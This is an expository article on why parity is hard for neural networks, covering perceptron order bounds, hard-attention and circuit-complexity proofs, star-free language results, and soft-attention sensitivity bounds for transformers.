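# Why parity is hard for transformers and other neural networks

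## Parity, its lookalikes, and what it means to recognise a language

Parity is the property of being even or odd. In computer science, it is also the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. PARITY, in capitals, is the set of all strings for which the answer is yes. For example, 10110 belongs to the set because it has three 1s, but 1001, which has two, and the empty string, which has none, do not. Some authors use the set of strings with an even number of 1s instead, which only swaps the yes and no answers.

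Computing parity is among the easiest tasks for an ordinary program. Neural networks have had trouble with it since the 1960s, though the difficulty has differed with each new kind of network. Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, can compute parity in principle, but those trained on short strings rarely learn a rule that works on longer ones. "Parity is hard" can refer to several quite different claims, and distinguishing them requires some definitions.

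### A machine with two states

A finite automaton reads a string once, from left to right, and remembers only which of a fixed list of states it is in. PARITY needs two states, "even" and "odd". The machine starts in "even", stays in its current state when it reads a 0, and switches to the other state when it reads a 1. It accepts the string if it ends in "odd".

On 10110 it goes from "even" to "odd" at the first 1, stays there on the 0, returns to "even" at the second 1, moves to "odd" at the third, and stays there through the last 0, so it accepts. It needs only one bit of memory, however long the string is.

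Modular counting means deciding whether the number of 1s leaves a given remainder on division by m. The automaton has m states in a ring, and each 1 moves it one step around. PARITY is the case m = 2.

Theorists call a language (a set of strings) regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly its members. Some regular languages involve counting round a cycle, and these are called periodic. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, describes PARITY as in some sense the simplest periodic regular language, and points out that a kind of network that cannot compute PARITY can therefore recognise almost none of the others. Parity also arises in more natural tasks. For example, evaluating "it is not the case that it is not the case that p" requires knowing whether the number of negations is even.

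### What counts as recognising

A neural network for this kind of task outputs a number between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the string is in the language. In the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), the network accepts a string when that number is at least ½. A network recognises a language if, with one setting of its parameters, it accepts every string in the language and rejects every other string, whatever the length.

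The words "at every length" matter because if length is capped, every language is finite. A large enough lookup table could then recognise any language, and most of the distinctions theorists care about would disappear. Real models always have some maximum input length, but Strobl and colleagues argue that this maximum keeps growing and that some of the theoretical limits already appear in practice at modest lengths. They give PARITY as their example.

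### A recurrent network and a transformer

A recurrent network works much like an automaton. It keeps a state, which is a vector of numbers, and updates it at each symbol by the rule h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)), where x(t) is the symbol at step t and f is the same function at every step. It can compute PARITY by keeping one number in the state and flipping its sign at every 1. Hahn notes that even simple recurrent networks can compute all regular languages. Some newer recurrent designs restrict f for speed or stability, which can leave them unable to flip the sign.

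A transformer has no running state. It processes all positions at once, in a number of layers that does not depend on the length of the string. It first turns each symbol into a vector, then adds a positional encoding, a vector that depends on the symbol's position, because attention alone does not account for order.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. For a given position, an attention head computes a query vector q; for every position j it computes a key vector k(j) and a value vector v(j). All of these are linear functions of the vectors already there. The score of position j is the dot product of q and k(j), up to a scaling constant, and the head turns scores into weights with the softmax function:

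weight(j) = exp(score(j)) / [exp(score(1)) + … + exp(score(n))]

The head then returns the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average. If all scores are equal and the value at each position is the bit itself, the head returns the fraction of 1s, k/n. This is 3/5 for 10110 and 0.06 for a string of fifty bits with three 1s. The automaton's rule depends on the count k, and much of the later argument relies on the difference between k and k/n. A layer usually has several heads in parallel. In models that generate text, a causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions.

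The feedforward layer follows attention and is a small network of two linear maps with the function max(0, x) between them. It acts on each position separately, so information can move between positions only through the averages that attention computes. Both layers add their output to their input instead of replacing it.

The last component is layer norm. It takes the vector at one position, subtracts the mean of its entries, and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (Most versions then rescale the result with learned parameters.) The value of ε matters a lot for parity. A vector with the two entries s and −s has mean 0 and variance s², so layer norm turns s into s/√(s² + ε). With ε = 0, the result is 1 or −1 for any nonzero s, however small. With ε = 0.00001, a typical value, an s of 0.001 becomes about 0.3, and an s of 0.00001 becomes about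 0.003. So layer norm can enlarge every nonzero difference to full size only if ε = 0.

To answer, the network converts the final vector at one position, usually the last symbol or an extra token at the front, to a probability.

### Sensitivity

PARITY differs from most other simple languages in that flipping any bit of any string changes the answer. The sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of positions where flipping that one bit changes the answer. For example, 1101 has three 1s, and flipping any of its four bits changes the count to two or four, so its sensitivity is 4. Every string of length n has sensitivity n, which is the maximum possible for any function.

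Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ strings of length n. For PARITY it is n. MAJORITY, the set of strings with more than half 1s, has a more typical value. At length 5, a string needs at least three 1s to be in MAJORITY. Ten strings have exactly three 1s, and flipping any of those 1s changes the answer. Another ten have exactly two 1s, and flipping any of their three 0s changes it. No single flip changes the answer for the other twelve strings, so the average is 20 × 3 / 32 = 1.875. The average sensitivity of MAJORITY grows like √n, because only strings near the border between the two answers contribute, and their share of the total shrinks as n grows. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) also work this out in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*.

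*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives a version of the definition that also covers networks with graded outputs. It labels the two answers +1 and −1, squares the change in output for each flip, adds up the squares and divides by 4. If a function has only two answers, each flip that changes the answer contributes 2² = 4 to the sum, so the formula gives the plain count of such flips. For the average of n bits, also written as ±1, each flip changes the output by only 2/n, so the average sensitivity is 1/n, compared with n for PARITY.

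### Languages that look like parity

Several languages resemble PARITY closely enough that people mix them up, or expect a network that handles one to handle the other. The table lists five, with their average sensitivity at two input lengths.

| Language | A string belongs if | Length 5 | Length 101 | What is enough to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | its number of 1s is odd | 5 | 101 | every bit |
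| MAJORITY | more than half its bits are 1 | 1.875 | about 8 | the fraction of 1s |
| EVEN PAIRS | an even number of neighbouring pairs are unequal | 2 | 2 | the two end symbols |
| FIRST | its first bit is 1 | 1 | 1 | one bit |
| All 1s | it contains no 0 | 0.3125 | almost 0 | whether a 0 occurs |
| Even length | its length is even | 0 | 0 | the last position's number |

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) chose FIRST as one of the simplest languages in which a single symbol decides the answer. To recognise it, a transformer needs one head that puts most of its weight on position 1. FIRST is the k = 1 case of k-parity, the task of finding the parity of k particular bits out of n. Such tasks stay manageable as long as k is small, although learning which bits count is a separate problem.

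MAJORITY is easy for attention even though it depends on every bit and, on strings near the border, flipping any one of about half the bits changes the answer. Kozachinskiy and colleagues compute it with one layer and one head, which weights all positions equally to get the fraction of 1s. They then compare that fraction with ½, with a small correction for ties. This takes one threshold, whereas computing PARITY from the same fraction would take n thresholds, one between each pair of adjacent values from 0/n to n/n. For a string of 1,000 bits, those thresholds are 0.001 apart.

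Even length is the most misleading lookalike because its automaton is nearly the same as PARITY's. Both have two states and switch between them, but the even-length automaton switches on every symbol instead of only on the 1s. On strings of only 1s, the two tasks are the same, except that odd and even are swapped. A transformer, however, can recognise even length almost without using the symbols. The positional encoding that Chiang and Cholak use contains the term cos(iπ), which is +1 at even positions i and −1 at odd ones, so the vector at the last position already holds the answer before the first layer. A test of parity on strings of 1s alone would therefore test the positional encoding.

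EVEN PAIRS contains the binary strings with an even number of unequal neighbouring pairs. For example, the neighbouring pairs in 0110100 are 01, 11, 10, 01, 10 and 00. Four of the six are unequal, so the string belongs. Each unequal pair is a switch between 0 and 1, and after an even number of switches the string is back at the symbol it started with. The condition therefore just means that the first symbol equals the last. Formally this is still a parity, taken over a new string that has a 1 for each unequal pair and a 0 for each equal one. But flipping a bit in the middle of the original string changes two of the new bits, which leaves their parity the same, so only the first and last symbols affect the answer. A network can get the right answer on EVEN PAIRS by fetching those two symbols and comparing them, without counting anything.

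The number of states a language needs is a poor guide to how hard it is for a transformer. Hahn gives the example of the language of strings that contain only 1s, which needs two states, as PARITY does. One attention head can detect a 0, and the string is rejected if there is one. Only the string of all 1s has sensitivity n in this language, whereas every string does under PARITY. Fixing any single bit to 0 also determines the answer regardless of the other bits, while under PARITY the answer remains undetermined until every bit is fixed.

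### What perceptrons cannot do

The oldest theorem about parity and neural networks comes from *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969). The book defines a perceptron as a machine that computes a set of partial predicates, each of which returns 0 or 1 depending on some part of the input. The machine multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the products, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold.

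The power of such a machine depends on how much of the input each predicate may use. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) define the order of a function as the smallest number of input points per predicate that suffices to compute it. AND, OR and MAJORITY have order 1, because each can be computed by adding the bits and comparing the sum to a threshold. Exclusive or, which is the parity of two bits, has order 2, because it is true exactly when x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ > 0, and the product needs both bits. They prove that the parity of n bits has order n, so at least one predicate has to depend on the entire input.

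*Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023), a walk through the mathematics of *Perceptrons*, gives a short version of the proof. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Suppose a perceptron computes the parity of n bits and none of its predicates uses more than k of them. Any predicate on k bits is a weighted sum of products of at most k bits, so one can assume that the predicates are such products.
2. Rearranging the bits of a string does not change its parity. One can therefore average the machine over all rearrangements of the input. It still gives the right answers, and now all products of the same size i have the same weight b(i).
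3. In a string with t 1s, the number of products of size i that equal 1 is the number of ways to choose i things from t. That number is a polynomial in t of degree i. The total vote is then a polynomial f(t) of degree at most k.
4. For parity, f must lie on the "no" side of the threshold at t = 0, on the "yes" side at t = 1, back on the "no" side at t = 2, and so on up to t = n. It crosses the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can do so at most k times, so k is at least n.

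A predicate that depends on the whole input also needs a large weight. Under another result from the book, which Liu works through, if the averaged machine has to keep odd and even strings a fixed distance of 1 apart, the weight b(n) has size at least 2ⁿ⁻¹. For 20 bits, that is 524,288.

The book proves more than that a perceptron cannot compute exclusive or, though people often reduce it to that. In a comment posted online under his name, Minsky complains about this and restates the result. He says that in networks with one layer of threshold units below the output, many of the units must each have inputs from every point. The blog post *Minsky The Theorist* (2016) treats the theorems as the first strong lower bounds for a large class of Boolean circuits, more than a decade early. It also says that readers wrongly assumed the limits of one layer apply to several layers. *The Head Complexity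 of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) uses the book's technique of reducing the network to the sign of a polynomial, and shows that one attention layer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1.

### The 1986 solution

In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published backpropagation, a method for training networks with hidden layers, and used parity as one of their test problems. They explained that parity is hard because the most similar patterns, those that differ by a single bit, need different answers. They were describing sensitivity, though they did not use the term.

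The solution that training produced uses n hidden units for n bits. Chiang and Cholak write it out in matrices. Every hidden unit takes input from every bit, as the perceptron theorem would lead one to expect, and receives their sum k, which is the number of 1s. The first unit switches on if k is at least 1, the second if k is at least 2, and so on up to n. The output unit adds the hidden units with alternating signs, +1, −1, +1, −1, and compares the result with ½. For 10110, k is 3 and the hidden units have values 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which is above ½, so the string is odd. With a fourth 1, the sum would be 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. The alternating signs let the output switch n times as k rises from 0 to n, whereas a single threshold on k allows only one switch.

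Besides describing such a network, Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on patterns of two to eight bits. The one they report in detail had four inputs and four hidden units, and it reached a solution after 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen possible patterns. Its solution mirrored the scheme above, counting 0s instead of 1s. For two bits, the exclusive-or problem, they ran the training hundreds of times and it got stuck only twice.

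This success is real but narrow. The training set contained every n-bit string, so the network never had to handle one it had not seen. It also works only on strings of exactly n bits, so it does not recognise any language by the definition above, which requires the same parameters to work at every length.

### Four questions

Whether a network "can do parity" is therefore at least four questions, and the answers come apart.

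Expressivity concerns whether any setting of the parameters computes the function, and the perceptron theorem gives a negative answer. Expressivity is no longer the only question, but it was for the perceptron. Minsky and Papert studied it because learning seemed settled, since the perceptron's learning rule will find a set of weights that solves a problem if one exists.

A network can recognise a language without being confident. If it outputs 0.51 for every string in PARITY and 0.49 for every other string, it recognises the language perfectly, but its outputs are nearly useless as probabilities. The usual measure of their quality is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. In base 2, for a string in the language, an output of 0.99 gives a cross-entropy of about 0.01 bits, 0.51 gives 0.97, and a coin toss gives 1. Strobl and colleagues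 define a stricter kind of recognition in which the cross-entropy must stay below a fixed bound on all strings. This is equivalent to requiring a margin, a fixed distance between the output and the threshold that does not shrink as the strings get longer.

Training from a random start may fail to find parameters that recognise a language, even when such parameters exist and have a margin. Chiang and Cholak showed with examples that existence, margin and learnability are separate questions with different answers. They built a transformer that recognises PARITY at every length, but its output approaches ½ as strings get longer. Layer norm with ε = 0 keeps the output away from ½. Training a transformer of the same size still did not find a solution.

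They did not list length generalisation as a separate question, but they found that transformers that had learned FIRST on short strings did badly on long ones. To be correct on strings longer than any in the training set, a network must have learned the rule itself, not just a pattern that agrees with the rule up to the length of the longest training string. The question does not arise for the 1986 network, which has n inputs and so cannot take a string of n + 1 bits.

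## Hard attention: a proof that parity cannot be computed

Soft attention is difficult to analyse because it gives every position some weight and the exponentials in the softmax produce awkward real numbers. The first proof that transformers cannot compute parity therefore used a simpler model, unique hard attention. In this model, a head computes its scores as usual, then returns the value at the highest-scoring position. If several positions tie, a fixed rule picks one, usually the leftmost. Hahn proved that no transformer of this kind recognises PARITY, and defended the simplification by citing studies in which trained transformers often concentrated their attention on one or a few positions.

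### A head that reads the leftmost 1

Suppose a transformer has one layer with one head, and the score of each position is its bit. All the 1s tie for the highest score and ties go to the left, so the head returns the value at the leftmost 1.

If the first bit is 1, the leftmost 1 is at position 1 whatever the other bits are, so the head always returns the same value. The network computes its answer at the last position from only that value and the last bit, which reaches the output because each layer adds its result to its input. The network therefore gives 1000 and 1100 the same answer, although 1000 has an odd number of 1s and 1100 has an even number.

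One fixed bit is enough here because every position reads from the same place. If the head instead returns the nearest 1 to the left, we can fix every tenth bit to 1. Each position then has a fixed 1 within ten steps to its left, so the head's result depends on at most nine free bits, and 90% of the string is still free. Fixing the preferred bit of every position would fix the whole string, because position 50 reads position 49 if it holds a 1, position 51 reads position 50, and so on.

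### Removing one layer at a time

Hahn's theorem extends this to every transformer with unique hard attention. For any such transformer and any fraction C below 1, say 0.9, there is a constant c such that, at every sufficiently large input length n, we can fix some of the bits, leaving at least Cn free, so that the output depends on at most c of the free bits.

Once Cn is larger than c, at least one free bit has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the network's answer. The strings that fit the fixed bits therefore fall into pairs with one right and one wrong answer each, so the network is right on exactly half of them. These strings are only a small part of all strings of length n, so the theorem proves that errors exist at every large length, but not that they are common.

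Hahn assumes that each head reads one position, that the number of layers and heads is the same for every input length, and that the alphabet is finite. The proof holds for any parameter size and activation function, and for any positional encoding that does not depend on the symbols. The network's internal states do not have to be vectors. Even a feedforward layer that could compute any function would not help the network compute parity, because it acts on one position at a time.

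The proof removes the attention layers one by one, from the bottom up. Suppose that just before the lowest remaining attention layer, the vector at each position depends on at most c input bits. In an ordinary transformer, c starts at 1 because each vector depends only on the symbol at its position. Hahn then fixes more bits in three stages.

1. There are n vectors and each depends on at most c bits, so only a small share of the bits can affect a large number of vectors. Hahn fixes those bits, and it does not matter to which value.
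2. The query of a head depends on the vector at its own position, which can take at most 2ᶜ values. For each value, Hahn ranks all positions by the highest score they could possibly reach and takes k candidates from the top, each with at least one bit that affects none of the others. If the fixed bits give one candidate its highest possible score, no position further down the ranking can win, and the head's result depends only on the bits behind the k candidates. Where one vector is a candidate for a great many heads, Hahn fixes its bits immediately to the value that settles the most heads at once.
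3. Hahn then fixes a small random share of the remaining bits. A head escapes only if all k of its candidates miss their best value, and the probability of this shrinks exponentially as k grows. In a long string there are so many heads that a few would probably still escape. The Lovász local lemma, a result from probability theory, solves this problem. If each bad event is unlikely enough and depends on only a few others, there is a nonzero chance that none of them happens. So some choice of bits settles every head, with the same k at every length.

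The first two stages limit how many heads share a bit, which makes the lemma usable. After all three stages, each vector above the attention layer depends on at most c × (2ᶜkH + 1) bits, where H is the number of heads. Because this number is bounded, one can treat the layer as part of the input and repeat the procedure on the next layer. When no attention layers are left, the output depends on a bounded number of bits.

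This bound grows fast. With one head and k = 10, which is far smaller than the proof needs, c rises from 1 to 21 after one layer and to about 440 million after two. The theorem therefore describes what happens as strings become arbitrarily long and gives no useful estimate of the length at which a particular network starts to fail.

The same argument covers any language for which fixing some constant share of the symbols can never settle the answer. MAJORITY is one such language, because the answer can still go either way after 40% of the bits are fixed. The argument does not cover the language of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, because a single a in the second half rules a string out. Hahn shows that hard attention can recognise this language, using one head to find the length of the string and another to look for a misplaced symbol.

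### Parity and shallow circuits

The idea of fixing inputs comes from research on Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so recognising a language takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. The class AC0 contains the languages recognised by circuit families with constant depth and size at most polynomial in n, where AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs.

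Parity is not in AC0. This is easy to see for a circuit that is an OR of many ANDs. Each AND has to include all n bits, because flipping a missing bit would change the parity but leave the AND true. Each AND therefore accepts exactly one string, so the circuit needs one AND for each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ odd strings, or about 537 million for 30 bits.

More layers reduce the size, but not to a polynomial. Ajtai, and independently Furst, Saxe and Sipser, proved this in the early 1980s. According to *On the correlation of parity and small-depth circuits*, Yao and Håstad later improved the bound, showing that a size of exp(n^Θ(1/(d−1))) is both necessary and sufficient for a circuit of depth d. This is exponential in roughly the (d−1)th root of n.

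Furst, Saxe and Sipser used random restrictions, fixing most of the inputs to random values. An OR gate with many inputs will then almost certainly have an input fixed to 1, which makes its output 1. An AND gate with many inputs will almost certainly have an input fixed to 0, which makes its output 0. Only gates with few free inputs still matter, and one can rewrite an AND of small ORs as an OR of small ANDs. The rewritten gates then merge with the layer above, so the circuit becomes one layer shallower. Parity does not get simpler, because the parity of the whole string is still the parity of the free bits, possibly with yes and no swapped. Repeating this leads to a very shallow circuit that would have to compute the parity of many bits, which is impossible.

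Hahn's proof has the same structure but chooses the bits in a new way, because the circuit proofs did not seem to extend to networks that compute with real numbers. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) got around this difficulty in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proving that every language recognised by a transformer with unique hard attention is in AC0, whatever kind of numbers the network uses.

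Their proof replaces each vector with a record of everything that went into it. At the start, the record contains the symbol, its position and the length of the string. Each layer adds the records that its heads fetched. One can compute the original vector from the record. With one head, the record doubles in length at each layer. For a binary string of length 1,000, it takes 22 bits at first, 44 after one layer and 88 after two. In general, the number of bits is proportional to log n. Each score also needs at most a number of bits proportional to log n, since only the order of the scores matters and one can replace each score with its rank.

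Any function of about log n bits has a lookup table of polynomial size, which a circuit of depth 3 can implement. The circuit computes all the attention scores in parallel and compares every pair. For each position, an AND gate checks whether its score is at least as high as all the others. A few more gates find the leftmost position with the highest score, and another few copy its record. Each layer of the transformer therefore adds a constant depth, and the whole circuit is in AC0. Since parity is not in AC0, the transformer cannot recognise it.

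This bound is not tight, because AC0 contains languages that unique hard attention cannot recognise. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention*, give the example of approximate majority. Some AC0 circuits accept every string with at least two thirds 1s and reject every string with at most one third, and may give either answer in between. Hard attention cannot do this, because by Hahn's theorem we can fix 10% of the bits so that the output depends on at most c of the others. Whatever values those c bits take, setting all the remaining bits to 1 gives a string with nearly 90% 1s or more, and setting them to 0 gives one with little more than 10% at most. The network gives both strings the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong.

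### The languages that masked hard attention recognises

Circuits give an upper limit on what hard attention can do, but for one version we know the full set of languages it can recognise. In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) showed that hard-attention transformers with strict masking and no positional encodings recognise exactly the star-free languages. Strict masking means that each position can read only earlier positions, not itself.

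A star-free language can be built from single symbols by union, concatenation and complement, without the star operation, which allows any number of repetitions. The language of strings like ababab is star-free even though it involves repetition, because it consists of the strings that do not start with b, do not end with a, and contain neither aa nor bb. The regular languages that are not star-free are the periodic ones, including PARITY.

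The proof uses linear temporal logic, whose formulas are true or false at each position of a string. Its main operator is "since", and "P since Q" is true at a position if Q was true at some earlier position and P has been true at every position in between. Hard attention works in a similar way. If a head reads the most recent position where S is true and returns whether V is true there, the formula "(not S) since (S and V)" gives the same result. Without positional encodings, the network's vectors take only finitely many values, so one can describe each vector with true-or-false statements and translate the whole network into a formula. Yang and colleagues also translate formulas into networks.

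A string of 1s shows why this kind of network cannot count. Without positional encodings, every position starts with the same vector. In the first layer, position 1 has nothing earlier to read and all the other positions read identical vectors, so only position 1 can become different. In the second layer, position 2 can read only position 1. Every later position can read both kinds of vector, and attention selects the same kind for all of them, so position 2 can now differ from the later ones. After k layers, positions 1 to k may all have different vectors, but all later positions still share the same one. A network with three layers therefore gives 1111 and 11111 the same answer, although their parities differ.

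Sinusoidal positional encodings help with some periodic languages. If their frequencies are rational, the encodings repeat after some number of positions, so each position's vector contains its position number modulo some m. Yang and colleagues proved that the network then recognises exactly the regular languages in AC0. This lets it recognise strings of even length, for example, but still not PARITY, because the encodings contain no information about how many 1s came before a position. The original transformer used irrational frequencies, which this result does not cover, but the proofs by Hahn and by Hao and colleagues hold for any positional encoding.

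| Language | Masked, no positional encoding | Masked, rational sinusoidal encoding | Any positional encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1s | yes | yes | yes |
| EVEN PAIRS | yes | yes | yes |
| Even length | no | yes | yes |
| Some a's, then as many b's | no | no | yes |
| MAJORITY | no | no | no |
| PARITY | no | no | no |

The exact class of languages the network recognises depends on the details of the model. If positions can also read themselves, the network cannot distinguish a repeated symbol from a single one, so it cannot recognise the language of strings like ababab. *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) showed that the rule for breaking ties also matters. A masked head that breaks ties to the right can read the symbol just before it by giving all earlier positions the same score. If all heads break ties to the left, they cannot do this, and the network recognises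 only some of the star-free languages. None of these changes makes PARITY recognisable.

### Other regular languages and counting modulo m

Hahn uses algebra to define the regular languages that, like PARITY, hard attention cannot recognise. In terms of automata, a regular language is in AC0 if there is some number s such that no word whose length is a multiple of s moves its smallest automaton around a cycle of two or more states. For the language of even-length words, s = 2 works, because every such word leaves the automaton in the state where it started. For PARITY no s works, because a 1 followed by s − 1 zeros swaps the states "even" and "odd". Hard attention cannot recognise any regular language that has no such s. Barceló and colleagues proved that it can recognise all the others with a suitable positional encoding.

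A hard-attention transformer cannot count 1s modulo m for any m ≥ 2, and Hahn's theorem gives a short proof. The language here is the set of strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of m. The theorem lets us fix bits until the output depends on only c of the free ones. If the string is long enough, we can set the other free bits so that the number of 1s is a multiple of m. Flipping one of these other bits changes the count by 1, so the string is no longer in the language, but the network's output stays the same.

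First-order formulas over strings can state which symbol is at a position and which of two positions comes first. According to Strobl and colleagues, periodic positional encodings also let formulas state that a position's number has a given remainder modulo m, and arbitrary encodings let them state any property of a single position's number. Neither lets a formula state that the number of 1s has a given remainder.

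A direct remedy for circuits is to add gates that count their inputs modulo m, since a single gate that counts modulo 2 computes parity. However, Smolensky proved in 1987 that gates for one prime p do not allow constant-depth circuits of polynomial size to count modulo a different prime.

### What changes when a head can average

All of these proofs depend on each head reading a single position. In the example with the leftmost 1, suppose the head instead averages over all positions that tie for the highest score. Fixing the first bit to 1 no longer makes the head ignore the other 1s, because they are still part of the average. If all positions have the same score, the head returns the fraction of 1s, which still depends on every remaining bit after some are fixed.

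The circuit proof fails for averaging heads for a related reason. With unique hard attention, the number of possible vectors grows only polynomially with n. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, count on the order of n vectors at the input, n² after one layer and n⁴ after two. A head that averages can return the mean of any subset of positions, and there are exponentially many subsets. Hao and colleagues point out that their bound of log n bits does not hold for these heads. They also note that averaging heads can recognise MAJORITY, which is outside AC0, and Barceló and colleagues showed that they can also recognise PARITY.

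Real transformers use softmax, which averages, but Yang and colleagues argue that hard attention may be more realistic in one respect. In practice, training does not find the soft-attention transformers that compute parity, so a model that cannot compute parity is closer to what people observe.

MAJORITY is a good test of this argument, because hard attention cannot recognise it either. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on both tasks. The networks learned MAJORITY, and some that had trained on strings of at most 32 bits solved it at 256 bits. On PARITY they failed even at eight bits. With 65,536 training examples, their accuracy on those same examples was only between 49.7% and 59.1%. A limit that applies to arbitrarily long strings cannot explain a failure on eight bits, and Altabaa and colleagues attribute it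 mainly to the training process. The hard-attention proof therefore correctly predicts that transformers fail on PARITY, but it probably does not explain why.

But averaging needs enough numerical precision. Jerad and colleagues combine their result with one by Li and Cotterell to show that, if the number of bits per number stays fixed as strings grow and there are no positional encodings, masked soft attention is no more powerful than masked hard attention that breaks ties to the left. Under these conditions it can recognise neither PARITY nor MAJORITY, because rounding eventually makes neighbouring fractions of 1s equal. In a 256-bit string these fractions are still about 0.004 apart, a difference that 32-bit numbers can easily represent, so the networks that learned MAJORITY were far from this limit.

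## Soft attention: one symbol counts for less as the string grows

Hahn's proof for hard attention does not cover heads that average, so for soft attention Hahn bounds how much each symbol can matter. Lemma 5 of the same paper states that changing one symbol in a string of length n moves the network's final vector by at most a constant divided by n. The constant depends on the parameters but not on the string. The final vector is computed at an extra end-of-string symbol, which is never the symbol being changed.

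### From one head to many layers

When an attention head scores all n bits equally and returns the fraction of 1s, flipping one bit changes its output by 1/n, which is 0.1 for 10 bits, 0.01 for 100 and 0.001 for 1,000.

A head with unequal scores can favour one position, but if all scores lie between −A and A, that position's weight is at most e^A / (e^A + (n − 1)e^(−A)), which is less than e^(2A)/(n − 1). The table gives the highest possible weight for three ranges of scores.

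| Length n | All scores equal | Scores from −1 to 1 | Scores from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.9996 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.069 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0073 | 0.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0000074 | 0.022 |

Every column eventually falls like 1/n, but the last one hardly moves before n reaches the thousands.

Hahn extends this to several layers by induction. Before the first layer, a flip has moved the vector at the flipped position by some fixed distance and has not moved any other vector. Now suppose that, after some number of layers, the flip has moved the vector at its own position by at most a constant and every other vector by at most a constant divided by n. In the next layer, three things change in the average that a head returns at one of the other positions:

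1. The value at the flipped position has changed by up to a constant, but its weight is at most e^(2A)/(n − 1), so it contributes a change of order 1/n.
2. The values at all other positions have changed by order 1/n, and the average of such changes is no larger than the largest of them.
3. The weights have changed too. The flipped position has a new score, but its weight is of order 1/n both before and after, so only that much weight can move. The query has also changed by order 1/n, which changes the weights by a total of the same order.

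The feedforward layer then multiplies any difference by at most a constant, so the bound still holds. Hahn's printed induction covers only the changed values. Hahn and Rofin also cover the changed weights, as does *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) for a language model with a causal mask. In that model, the effect of a prompt of P tokens after t more tokens is at most a constant times P(log t)^(L−1)/t, where L is the number of layers. The logarithms arise because the mask leaves positions soon after the prompt with few other tokens to average over, and these positions pass some of the prompt's effect on to later ones.

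The constant can grow quickly with depth. If each layer adds the average of all vectors to every vector, a flip that changes one vector by 1 moves the others by 1/n after one layer, 3/n after two and 7/n after three. After twelve layers it moves them by 4,095/n, or about 4 for a string of 1,000 symbols. The lemma therefore requires the number of layers to stay fixed as the strings grow.

### What this does to confidence

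Flipping any one bit of a string gives a string with the opposite parity. Suppose the network's outputs for the two strings, before conversion to probabilities, differ by at most δ. The lowest average cross-entropy it can reach on the pair is log₂(1 + e^(−δ/2)) bits, with outputs of δ/2 and −δ/2 on either side of the threshold. This is about 0.01 bits for δ = 10, 0.68 for δ = 1, and 0.96 for δ = 0.1. All strings of length n can be divided into such pairs, and δ shrinks like 1/n, so the cross-entropy approaches 1 bit as n grows, the same as for random guessing.

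Hahn's Theorem 6 states this for predicting the next symbol. A two-state automaton writes random bits. Whenever the number of 1s so far is even, it stops with probability p. If it doesn't stop, it writes another 0 or 1 with equal probability. With p = ½, a predictor that tracks the parity has an average cross-entropy of 1.25 bits per symbol, and one that uses only the overall frequency of each symbol has 1.56. According to the theorem, a transformer's cross-entropy approaches 1.56 as the string grows. A recurrent network that tracks the parity can stay at 1.25.

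Theorem 6 limits a transformer's confidence but not its accuracy. Hahn explains that proving limits as strong as those for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. A proof that no soft-attention transformer can evaluate every Boolean formula would separate LTC0, a class of constant-depth circuits with threshold gates, from NC1, whose circuits can have depth proportional to log n. Theorists widely believed that the two classes differ, but nobody had proved it. This obstacle concerns formulas in general. A limit on accuracy cannot exist for parity, because Chiang and Cholak's transformer computes it correctly at every length.

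### Four premises

The proof needs each layer to be Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that the difference between two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the inputs. Ordinary feedforward layers meet this condition, but layer norm meets it only if ε is above zero. With ε = 0.00001, layer norm can stretch a difference by a factor of up to about 316. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the lemma in which the bound is multiplied by this factor plus one twice per layer. For two layers that comes to about 10 billion, so the premise holds in practice, but the resulting bound is too loose to be informative for strings of ordinary length.

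Attention scores must also stay within fixed limits. In most current language models they do so automatically, because layer norm fixes the length of each vector before the network computes queries and keys. But the limits can be very wide. In Pythia-160m, a small open language model, Xiang measured a median gap between the highest and lowest score of about 2 before training and 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3 afterwards. Since e^17 is about 24 million, the bound on the weights only starts to matter in texts of tens of millions of tokens. Some dilution occurs much earlier. Over the first thousand or so tokens, the effect of a changed prompt on the state of trained models shrank roughly like t^(−0.55) to t^(−0.7), depending on the model and layer, though the theorem does not predict these rates.

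Positional encodings must also stay bounded. Suppose the encoding contains the position number j and no layer norm precedes the attention layer. A head can then give position j the score −j, so position 1 gets at least 63% of the weight at every length. Sinusoidal encodings stay between −1 and 1, so they do not allow this.

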